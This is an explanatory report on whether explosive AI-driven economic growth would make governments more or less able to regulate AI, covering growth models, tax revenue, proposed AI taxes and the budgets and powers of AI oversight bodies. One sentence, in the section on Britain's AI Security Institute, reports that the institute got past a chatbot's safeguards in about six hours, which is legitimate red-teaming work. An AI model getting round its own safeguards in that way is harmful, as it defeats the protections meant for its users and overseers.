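# Would explosive AI-driven growth make governments more or less able to regulate AI?

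## What is explosive growth, and what does a government need in order to regulate?

Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Some economists and AI researchers think this could happen if AI learns to do most of the work people now do, but many others think it unlikely. If it did happen, governments would be overseeing the industry at the centre of the fastest economic expansion on record. It is unclear whether they would do this better or worse than they do today, because they could afford more inspectors but the industry could also afford more lobbyists.

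*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% annual growth in gross world product, the world economy's total output in a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) tightened the definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a slump doesn't count.

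A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. If g is the yearly growth rate written as a fraction, the economy doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% growth and about 2.6 years at 30%. Over a government's four-year term, the economy would grow by about an eighth at 3% and nearly triple at 30%.

### Why AI might bring it about

Davidson's argument starts with economic history. For most of history, more output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop made growth speed up. The yearly growth rate took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to climb from 0.3% to 3%. The loop ended in developed countries around 1880, because families began to have fewer children even as they grew richer. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a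 fairly steady rate of about 2% a year.

If AI could stand in for human workers, more output would again lead to more workers, who would raise output further. Suppose a firm can buy a machine worker for less than it pays a person. It spends part of this year's output on machine workers, they produce more next year, and the firm spends part of that larger output on still more of them. Some of them do research, which improves technology, and all of them can use the same new idea at once. The number of machine workers can double as fast as someone can build and power the chips, whereas a human population takes decades to double.

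Erdil and Besiroglu use the equation Y = A × K^β, where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of capital (which now includes machine workers), and β measures how much output rises when that stock grows. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output. Research raises A, but each idea takes more effort than the last. They borrow an estimate for the American economy that puts the exponent on research effort at 0.32, so doubling that effort raises A by only about a quarter. Growth accelerates whenever β and that exponent add up to more than 1, so β only has to exceed 0.68. If β is 1, doubling both capital and research effort multiplies output by about 2.5. The larger output then funds the next doubling in less time, and this continues until something runs short.

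Explosive growth may not require faster research. In another of their models, technology does not improve and a machine worker costs about $15,000. Growth still passes 30% a year if the economy saves at least a fifth of its income, a saving rate that Western countries have reached in the past. The result depends heavily on a guess about how much computation a human brain performs. If that guess is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

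Even the people who argue that explosive growth could happen don't consider it certain. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10% in the main text and about 30% in the guide to the appendices. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even.

### The bottleneck objection

Economists who doubt the forecast mostly doubt that AI can replace enough labour soon enough. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 written debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares innovation to an assembly line on which the slowest worker sets the pace. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the people they displace can help with the other half, and the work takes half as long, but this gain happens only once. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while innovation gets 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays the same. Clancy argues that a century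 of automation looked much like this.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, quantify the objection by fitting a model to American data on how fast machines have taken over tasks. They call the tasks that slow down the rest "weak links". If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth does explode, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are automated. These figures are preliminary, and they depend on dates of automation that Jones and Tonetti got by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking as the final weak link, because even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% of oversight that people must supply can hold back everything else.

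Besiroglu replies that output can grow very large before bottlenecks stop it. In the model built with Erdil, suppose people must still do a tenth of all tasks while machines do the rest at almost no cost. If tasks replace one another about as poorly as capital and labour do in American data, output can still rise a hundredfold. It then matters how long the rise takes, because a hundredfold increase averages 6% a year over eighty years and 36% over fifteen. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated a fast case in which AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Growth in their model goes to infinity within six years. They too find that growth can overcome bottlenecks only if automation spreads fast enough.

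So both camps accept that bottlenecks exist and disagree mainly about speed. Assuming AI can do most or all human tasks, Clancy gave a 10–20% chance that growth would be ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, and Besiroglu gave 65%.

Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) criticizes both reviews more broadly. Hammond objects that a small change in one parameter turns their models' runaway growth into ordinary growth. That seems overstated, since any β above 0.68 produces Erdil and Besiroglu's result, although he also doubts that the 0.32 behind this threshold would hold up. It is harder to answer his objections that a pizzeria's efficiency gains from size don't carry over to the whole economy, because people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and that somebody has to want what the machine workers produce. Hammond expects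 a dramatic but temporary speed-up. He also finds it hard to imagine present institutions surviving even a fraction of the pace that the reviews describe, which may matter more for regulation than the growth theory does.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its dangers, because breaking one link can do enormous damage. Years before any boom, someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Governments might therefore need to oversee AI well before growth gives them the money to pay for it.

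### Where growth stands at the end of 2026

So far AI's effect is easier to see in data-centre construction than in national output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November that building and equipping data centres had raised the level of American GDP by about 0.3% since mid-2024. The addition to growth in any one year is much smaller. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, the increase in GDP is about 0.6%. The estimate leaves out any effect of AI on productivity. It also comes from the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which, as Furman notes in *What If?*, tends to show small responses.

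That contribution looks small too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds little effect on aggregate productivity growth so far. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a broader measure of productivity, which excludes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, grew by 0.07%.

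But Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that investment in the American buildout will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways took in their day. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have also changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, an AI company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human research team working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI itself.

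These forecasts are broadly consistent with the productivity figures. The figures stop in early 2026, while METR's estimate describes the autumn, and a laboratory can automate its own research long before hospitals and building firms change how they work. Still, growth at the end of 2026 is far below 30%, so any claim about how governments behave under such growth has to rely on evidence from periods of slower growth.

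### What a government needs

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including its ability to tax, administer and enforce. Regulatory capacity is narrower. It is what a government has available to oversee one industry, judged against that industry's size and complexity, and it has five parts.

Legal authority comes from statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act or the AI laws of some American states, that let an agency demand documents, inspect, fine or forbid. Money pays for the work, which in AI can include costly computing power for running tests. Staff have to understand the technology, and the companies they oversee want to hire the same people. Staff also need information, because a company knows what its unreleased model can do before any official does, and an expert without access to the model has to rely on the company's public statements. Independence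 means that officials can reach and act on conclusions that the industry or their own ministers dislike.

These parts are poor substitutes for one another. An agency gains little from a tenfold budget if it has no right to inspect the model, or from a broad statute if it has only four engineers. Regulation therefore has weak links too, and growth that improved only one part, most obviously money, might improve oversight very little.

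Being able to regulate also differs from wanting to. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of England, which had the will to regulate but lacked the ability. From the 1780s to the 1840s it banned the export of key industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up and repealed the bans. With AI, governments may at first have the ability but lack the will. The largest training runs need so much hardware that governments could probably enforce limits on them for some time, but AI's economic and military value gives them strong reasons not to try.

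A last distinction is between absolute and relative capacity. Suppose an AI regulator's budget grows by 10% a year while the industry grows by 30%. After ten years the budget is 2.6 times as large and the industry nearly 14 times. The regulator can do far more than before, but its budget relative to the industry is less than a fifth of what it was. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the budgets of agencies that compile economic statistics would grow broadly in line with the economy. If regulators' budgets did the same, and the AI industry grew no faster than the rest of the economy, relative capacity would hold steady, but we can't safely assume either.

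### Regulation as a brake on growth

Strict enough regulation could prevent explosive growth. Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to cut off training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such measures are unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rules would have to hold across most of the world for decades. Over that time, better software and cheaper chips would make capable systems cheaper to train, so officials would have to monitor more people. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has had some effect but has not stopped proliferation. Davidson adds that explosive growth could occur even if only one country removed its own barriers to growth.

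The report's question therefore concerns a world where regulation has not stopped the boom, either because governments chose not to stop it or because they tried and failed. This makes weak oversight slightly more likely from the start. Oversight could still be strong, though, because many rules (safety tests, incident reports, liability for harm) are compatible with very fast growth, and a country with strict rules could be surrounded by a boom that began elsewhere.

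### Two rival answers

On one view, explosive growth would make governments more able to regulate AI. Tax revenue would rise with output, so governments could build well-equipped agencies without cutting other spending. Citizens who felt richer could more easily put safety ahead of a little extra income, and disruption to their work would give them reason to demand rules. Politicians would find reform easier to pass when there was enough money to compensate the people it hurt.

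The opposite view is that the industry would outgrow the government's ability to regulate it. Profits might escape taxes designed mainly for wages, and AI companies could outbid any agency for staff and outspend their opponents on politics. A government that depended on AI for revenue, growth and military strength would hesitate to threaten AI companies. Even a determined legislature might take two years to pass a law, and the industry could nearly double in that time.

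## Would tax revenue grow with the economy?

The optimistic view depends on tax revenue keeping up with the economy. Under explosive growth, revenue would probably rise a great deal but more slowly than output, because governments tend to tax wages more heavily than profits and investment income, and AI that replaces workers would shift income from wages to profits.

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers earn 60 and pay tax at 25%, which brings in 15. Capital owners receive the other 40 and pay 15%, which brings in 6. Total revenue is therefore 21% of output.

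Now suppose AI doubles output to 200 and the whole gain goes to capital. Workers still earn 60 and pay 15 in tax. Capital income is now 140 and yields 21 in tax. Total revenue rises from 21 to 36 but falls from 21% of output to 18%.

Tax rules for investment can reduce revenue further. Suppose owners spend 60 of their 140 on new data centres, and the law lets them deduct the whole cost from taxable profit at once instead of over several years, which is known as expensing. They pay tax on only 80, which yields 12, so total revenue is 27, or 13.5% of output. The economy is twice as large as before the boom, but the government has only 29% more revenue.

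Expensing lets a firm deduct the full cost of an investment in the first year. This mostly postpones tax, because the firm has nothing left to deduct later. When investment grows slowly, tax coming due from earlier years soon makes up for most of the tax being postponed. Suppose machines last five years and firms would otherwise deduct a fifth of the cost each year. If investment grows by 3% a year, those ordinary deductions add up to about 94% of what firms are currently spending, so expensing lets them deduct only an extra 6%. If investment grows by 30% a year, ordinary deductions cover only 63% of current spending, and expensing adds the other 37%. Expensing would therefore reduce tax revenue much more than it does in normal times, for as long as explosive growth lasted.

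### Projections for the United States

The American federal government relies heavily on taxing what people earn. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in 84% of its revenue in 2025, and the corporate income tax about 9%, according to *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The individual income tax also applies to dividends and capital gains (profits from selling shares and other assets), but usually at lower rates than those on wages. The top federal rate is 37% on wages, 23.8% on long-term capital gains and 21% on corporate profits, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, and much capital is held in retirement accounts and endowments that the law shelters from tax.

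*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) adds four scenarios to the CBO's thirty-year projections to show how AI might affect this system. In the CBO's own projections, productivity grows by 1.1% a year and federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175%.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, against the CBO's projection |
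|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points a year | None | The richest fifth, through wages and capital | 49% of GDP lower |
| Job losses | 0.5 points a year | 2% | The richest fifth, through wages and capital | 49% of GDP lower |
| Capital takes the gains | 1 point a year | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

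Inequality helps the budget in these scenarios because the richest fifth of households pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for the average household. A shift of income toward capital has the opposite effect. The last scenario has twice the extra growth of the two above it but reduces debt by the same amount. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains with capital owners, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP instead of 49%.

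This difference depends on Dynan and colleagues' assumption that the new capital income is taxed at 15%. An investment that earns just enough to be worth making is taxed at only about 10%, because of generous deductions. Income from existing assets, and profits above that ordinary return, are taxed at about 28% once corporate tax and capital gains tax are combined. Dynan and colleagues assume half the income is of each kind, which gives 19%, and then lower the rate to 15% to allow for evasion. The calculation is rough, and the true rate would be higher if most of AI's profits were far above the ordinary return.

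Revenue has little to do with these figures. In the shared-gains scenario, higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. Another 7 come from the old debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest rates. The other 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. For example, the law ties current retirees' pensions to prices, so they don't rise when the economy becomes more productive.

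The same is true of discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which pays for most federal agencies. In the shared-gains scenario it falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Part of that fall comes from the CBO's projection, which assumes that this spending will rise only with inflation for a decade. So the budget improves largely because the government shrinks relative to the economy, and spending more on agencies would undo some of that improvement. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen. Neither federal revenue nor non-defence discretionary spending has shown a trend relative to GDP for six decades, because legislators have kept adjusting both.

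Two shorter-range projections also find that AI's effect on the distribution of income would offset much of the revenue gain from growth. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, a study for the Yale Budget Lab, estimated that rapid AI growth, defined as GDP growth of 3.3% a year, would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, in 2030. That would cover about a tenth of the deficit the CBO expects that year. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

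*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) models four scenarios over ten years: an ordinary productivity boom, one that disrupts the labour market, one that improves health, and a combination of all three. A once-in-a-generation boom could reduce the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but five side effects could cancel more than half of the gain. People might live longer and draw pensions for longer, displaced workers might need support, income might shift to lightly taxed capital, interest rates might rise, and an AI arms race might increase defence spending. An AI regulator would have to compete with these demands for the new revenue.

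### Which results hold at 30% growth?

None of these models comes near explosive growth. In the fastest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, the economy is 35% larger after thirty years than it would be without AI. An economy growing at 30% a year would be that far ahead of the same baseline in about fifteen months.

The gap between taxes on labour and capital would still matter at that speed, but growth would affect revenue far more. If output in the imaginary economy grew by 30% a year for ten years while wages stayed at 60, output would reach about 1,379 and revenue about 213. Revenue would fall from 21% of output to 15.4%, but it would be about ten times what it was. If owners also reinvested half of all output and expensed it, revenue would be about 109, less than 8% of output but still about five times the starting amount. Harris and colleagues likewise found that the growth rate affects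 deficits far more than any other variable does.

Even in the second case, a constant share of revenue could pay for the best-funded AI regulator in history, but the regulator's budget would shrink relative to an industry that grew as fast as the economy.

The debt projections apply less well to explosive growth. Ten years of 30% growth would shrink a debt of 100% of GDP to about 7%, if the government borrowed nothing more and paid the interest out of revenue. But the CBO assumes that interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. If something similar held during explosive growth, the government would pay very high rates whenever it refinanced, and interest could absorb much of the new revenue. The spending assumptions don't apply at all. A budget that rose only with inflation would fall from 6.1% of GDP to about 0.4% in ten years, and it is hard to believe that Congress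 wouldn't change the law to prevent that.

Some features of the tax system that hardly matter at 3% growth would become important at 30%. The United States adjusts its income tax brackets for inflation but not for rising real incomes, so if wages did rise with the economy, most workers would soon reach the top rate. But a tax collected a year late would be worth 23% less relative to the economy, compared with 3% less today. Investors pay capital gains tax only when they sell, and if they die first, their heirs can avoid tax on the gain altogether. Much of the wealth from an AI boom could therefore stay in unsold shares for years, where the gains would not be taxed.

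Governments would also face large new demands on their revenue. If most people could no longer earn a living, voters would presumably want income support before more inspectors. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all present federal spending apart from defence and interest. The government could not afford this today. It might be able to after several years of explosive growth, but people who had lost their wages would need the money from the start.

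### Would revenue ever fall?

Some people doubt that AI will damage the tax base at all. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, calculated how far labour's share of income would have to drop before tax revenue fell. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* starts with a labour share of 57%, an average tax of 17% on labour income and total revenue of $4.7 trillion. Ordinary growth would raise revenue to $4.9 trillion the next year. The labour share would have to fall to about 52% within that year to cancel the increase, and to about 21% by the tenth year to hold revenue at its original level. ITIF considers such a fall close to implausible because the share has mostly stayed between 57% and 64% since the 1950s.

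The model's arithmetic is roughly right, but it compares each year's revenue with the original $4.7 trillion, which is the wrong baseline for judging whether a government can keep up with an industry. Its growth rate of a little over 4% a year appears to include inflation, so after ten years the economy is about one and a half times as large in dollar terms. Revenue of $4.7 trillion would then be about a third smaller as a share of GDP, and it would also buy less.

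ITIF also understates its own case, because when income moves from workers to capital, its model subtracts the lost tax on wages but adds no tax on the extra profits. If the government taxed those profits at 15%, it would lose only two cents of revenue on each dollar that moved. Ten years of ordinary growth would then raise revenue even if wages disappeared. At 30% growth, revenue would pass its starting level by the fourth year even if wages disappeared and the government collected nothing on the extra profits.

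So revenue would be very unlikely to fall in absolute terms. The argument from history is weaker. The labour share held up after the arrival of tractors and computers because displaced workers found other work, but in the standard models of explosive growth, machines can do most of the other work too. The weak-links argument is a better reason to expect workers to keep a large share. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those people could charge a great deal. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Aghion, Jones and Jones suggesting that the capital share might settle well below 100% even when machines do nearly everything.

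### What happened to revenue in 2026

The American government has already had a mild version of the expensing problem. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that corporate tax payments were down by 25%, or $96 billion, eleven months into the 2026 fiscal year, while profits rose. The Republicans' 2025 tax cuts let companies expense more of their investments, and technology companies were spending heavily on chips and data centres. Microsoft's current tax bill fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion while its income rose sharply.

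Corporate receipts fell by 16% in the first four months of the fiscal year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) attributed the decline to the larger deductions, which it said had offset underlying growth. By the end of April, receipts had dropped by 23%, from $255 billion to $197 billion, according to the CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

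Nobody knows how much of this is due to AI, because companies pay in quarterly instalments and give few details until they file their annual returns. Faler mentions several other causes: many companies had just finished paying a one-off charge, imposed in 2017, on overseas profits, the Treasury had loosened a minimum tax on large companies, and tariffs had complicated companies' accounts. The CBO had already expected corporate receipts to fall by about 11% over the full year. The actual fall was more than twice as steep, partly because businesses invested more than the CBO had forecast.

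Company accounts show a similar pattern for the year before. *Corporate America Paid Less Than Ever in 2025*, a report by the liberal Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, examined 706 profitable corporations and found that their average federal tax rate was 10.4%, about half the official 21%, and that 114 of them paid nothing. The government may not recover all of the postponed tax. In its February outlook, the Congressional Budget Office projected that the corporate tax would bring in 1.2% of GDP in 2036, compared with 1.5% in 2025 and an average of 1.7% over the past fifty years.

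Total federal revenue still grew, because people paid more even as companies paid less. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes each rose by 5% between October and April. Total receipts over eleven months were $4.8 trillion, up 3%, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The CBO's forecasts imply economic growth of about 5% over the year before adjusting for inflation, so revenue seems to have grown more slowly than the economy. Tariffs account for some of the gap. Customs receipts were $130 billion higher than a year earlier after seven months but only $55 billion higher after nine, The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reported. By then the government was refunding duties that the Supreme Court had struck down. The refunds and rising interest costs helped to push the full-year deficit to $1.99 trillion,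 according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

Several states did much better. Marsden (2026), in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*, reports that California's revenue projections rose by $53 billion over three budget years, mostly because investors made capital gains on technology shares and technology companies paid their staff more. New York raised its forecast for the current year by $8.1 billion as Wall Street's profits jumped. Minnesota expects a $5.7 billion surplus for 2028–29, including $5 billion carried over, and credits AI investment for much of the improvement in its outlook.

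These states gained because share prices responded to AI immediately, and some of the gains became taxable income well before the data centres had earned back their cost. But a fall in technology shares could wipe out much of the increase just as quickly, and California still expects deficits. A legislature would be unwise to rely on this revenue to hire permanent staff for an AI agency.

Since July 2026 Virginia has taxed a steadier source, charging data centres $0.011 for every kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. A data centre can't easily hide its electricity consumption or book it in another country, and it has to pay whether or not it makes a profit. But the state can keep only $600 million a year for its general budget and must put anything above that into a fund for refunds to the operators. Data centres reach that limit when they draw about 6.2 gigawatts on average, and beyond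 it the tax would add nothing more to the general budget however much the industry grew. Even without the limit, revenue would grow with electricity use and not with the value of what the data centres produce, so it would gradually fall relative to that value as chips became more efficient.

Other states differ on whether to tax data centres or attract them. North Carolina ended a sales tax exemption for their electricity and expects to raise about $21 million in the first year. Wisconsin's data centre exemptions could cost it $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028.

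### How could governments tax AI?

If wages shrank, governments would have to find another tax base. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages that taxation might pass through. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what it produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more AI.

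While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing what they buy. Labour taxes can't raise much when there is little labour income, but a consumption tax reaches everyone who spends, whether their money came from wages or AI shares. If the rate stays constant, the tax also doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or in ten years. An annual tax on ordinary investment returns makes it more expensive to delay spending, which discourages the investment that growth depends on.

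This plan would raise much of its revenue too late for a government that needs regulators early. A consumption tax misses income that owners reinvest, just as a profits tax with expensing does. If people consumed 80% of output, a 20% consumption tax would raise 16% of output. If owners reinvested most of their income to fund explosive growth and consumption fell to 30%, the same tax would raise 6%. The taxes that interfere least with a boom would therefore tend to raise the least revenue during it.

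In the later stage even this base disappears, because AI systems that build more AI systems don't buy consumer goods. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a forest, where taking too much now leaves less to grow and taking too little leaves people poor while the stock of wealth grows. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate on the AI capital stock equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%. If the stock grew by 30% a year after the tax, it would have to produce 34% of its own value each year, with 30 going to reinvestment and 4 to people through the tax. The tax would be about 12% of output, a smaller share than the American federal government collects now, although output would soon be many times larger.

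The current proposals for taxing AI differ mainly in whether they fall on consumption, on equipment or on unusually high profits.

| Tax | What the government would tax | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax or robot services tax | Purchases of AI services (a token is a small piece of text, the unit in which AI companies often bill) | Discourages useful business purchases unless it applies only to consumers |
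| Compute tax | Computing power used for AI | Discourages investment while people still depend on it for growth |
| Robot tax | Machines that replace workers | Discourages investment, as a compute tax does |
| Tax on economic rent | Income above what is needed to keep a resource or business in its present use | Officials struggle to tell rent from a reward for taking risks |
| Higher capital taxes | Profits, capital gains and inheritances | Reduces saving and investment, and capital can move abroad |
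| Wealth tax | The value of what rich people own | Valuing private companies is hard, and a federal version may be unconstitutional |

Token taxes suit the earlier stage, and governments that already have a value-added tax could collect them through it. Korinek and Lockwood would keep taxes on computing power and robots for the later stage. But some people want a compute tax sooner because the lost investment would slow AI down and give society time to adjust.

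Taxing economic rent is the most attractive option in theory. If an AI company earned ten times what it needed to stay in business, the government could take most of the excess without changing the company's decisions. A tax that allowed full expensing but no deduction for interest would do this, because deducting the full investment immediately cancels the tax on an investment that only covers its costs, but not on returns above that. By this argument, America's lost corporate revenue is partly an investment in later revenue. Such a tax would work as intended only if the government also paid out its share when investments lost money, which is hard to arrange. The government would also have to tax the profits heavily when they came, and the 21% corporate rate is not high for a tax on rent.

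Raising existing taxes would be simpler because it wouldn't require a new definition of an AI company or a new way of valuing wealth. Dynan and colleagues report a proposal by the legal scholar Zachary Liscow to restore earlier, higher tax rates on top incomes and companies and to end the rule that lets heirs escape tax on capital gains. ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital would slow research and investment while China is investing aggressively. That objection would be weaker during explosive growth than it is now, because returns would already be extraordinarily high. Governments could also collect AI profits by owning shares in AI companies.

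### Companies that can leave

Dynan and colleagues note that because capital moves across borders, a country that raises taxes alone would gain less revenue and lose more growth than if others raised theirs too. AI companies can shift profits abroad especially easily because much of their value lies in software and model designs. A company can assign ownership of these, along with the profits, to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which may then collect the tax instead. Some governments welcome this, as Ireland has with American technology companies.

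Explosive growth would make it harder to rely on taxing data centres, even though they are harder to move once built. If the stock of data centres grew by 30% a year, more than half of it would be under three years old at any time, even without counting replacements. A country that taxed data centres too heavily could lose most of its share of the industry within a few years, even if none of its existing ones closed, because companies would build new ones elsewhere.

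Customers are much less mobile than profits or data centres. A government can tax the AI services its residents buy, wherever the company's servers are, just as many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign software. This strengthens the case for the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Such taxes would raise more revenue in a country with many rich consumers than in one whose people had little to spend because they had lost their wages and owned few AI shares.

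## Would regulators get the money, staff and tools they need?

Governments would probably collect much more revenue during explosive growth, but politicians would decide whether an AI regulator got any of it. The regulator would then have to compete with AI companies to hire experts, whose pay would rise as the industry grew. AI tools could do some of the experts' work, though the companies would have the same tools.

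### How an agency's budget is set

The American government's main body for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes how NIST's budget is set. NIST drafts a request and sends it to the department, which fits it to its own priorities and passes it to the White House budget office. The president then sends a combined budget to Congress, where the House and Senate write separate versions and reconcile them. Even after the president signs the result, the executive branch reviews NIST's plan for spending the money.

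No step in the budget process ties funding to the size of the industry, and the process is slow. In June 2026 NIST was already preparing its request for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027. An industry growing by 30% a year would be about 42% larger when that year began and 84% larger when it ended. The money can also come late. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, but the president did not sign the law funding the Commerce Department until 23 January, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

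Suppose an agency starts with a budget of $1 for every $100 of revenue in the industry it oversees. Its budget grows by 3% a year and the industry's revenue by 30%. After six years, the budget is 19% larger and the industry's revenue is nearly five times as large, so the agency has about 25 cents for every $100.

A single large increase delays this by only a few years. The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. If Congress agreed, and the budget then grew by 3% a year while the industry grew by 30%, CAISI's budget would fall back to its old size relative to the industry in about four years.

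However, revenue is only a rough measure of a regulator's workload. If the same few companies build the most advanced models, a fivefold rise in sales doesn't mean that testing them takes five times as many people. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced models and has a little over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science and technology department AISI belonged to until this summer. Other work, such as investigating accidents and checking how banks and hospitals use AI, does grow with the industry.

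The cost of hiring specialists matters more. If their pay rose by 30% a year along with the industry, an agency that spent its whole budget on pay could afford only a quarter as many of them after six years, even though its budget had risen every year.

During the present boom, American budgets have followed political priorities more than the growth of the industry. The request that would more than double CAISI's budget would also cut NIST as a whole by 28%, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added, and the Commerce Department by 12.4%. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the administration also proposed cutting $707 million from the federal cybersecurity agency, which already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The Congressional Budget Office already projects that this kind of spending will fall relative to GDP.

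CAISI's proposed increase suggests that a government can favour AI work while cutting other spending. But not all of the $17 million would pay for oversight. According to Gates and Szakal, its purposes include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, speeding up innovation, and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI.

### What AI oversight bodies have now

The three best-known bodies lack different things.

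| Body | Resources | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | $11 million in fiscal 2026 | None of its own, so it relies on voluntary agreements |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | About 100 staff and £360 million, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | None of its own, so it relies on voluntary agreements |
| AI Office (European Union) | 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models | Can demand documents and access to models, order changes and impose fines |

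CAISI has very little money for the job it has been given. IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget a little higher, at $15 million, and still considers it too small. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending in 2025, or roughly CAISI's annual budget every hour. Van Nieuwerburgh projects an American AI buildout of 3.6% of GDP a year, which is around $100,000 for each dollar CAISI receives.

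AISI is much better funded. The £360 million figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), first published by the New York Times. AISI has about 100 staff and could hardly spend that much in one year, so the figure presumably covers several. *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, mentions an earlier award of £240 million, which may be part of the same total. The additional £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

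The institute's record suggests that a small expert team can accomplish a lot. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But companies don't tell its researchers how they train their models, and nobody has to act on what the researchers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that even the institute's early access to new models depends on the companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI oversight, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model or to halt its release. More money for AISI would not create those powers.

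The European Union has the opposite problem. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

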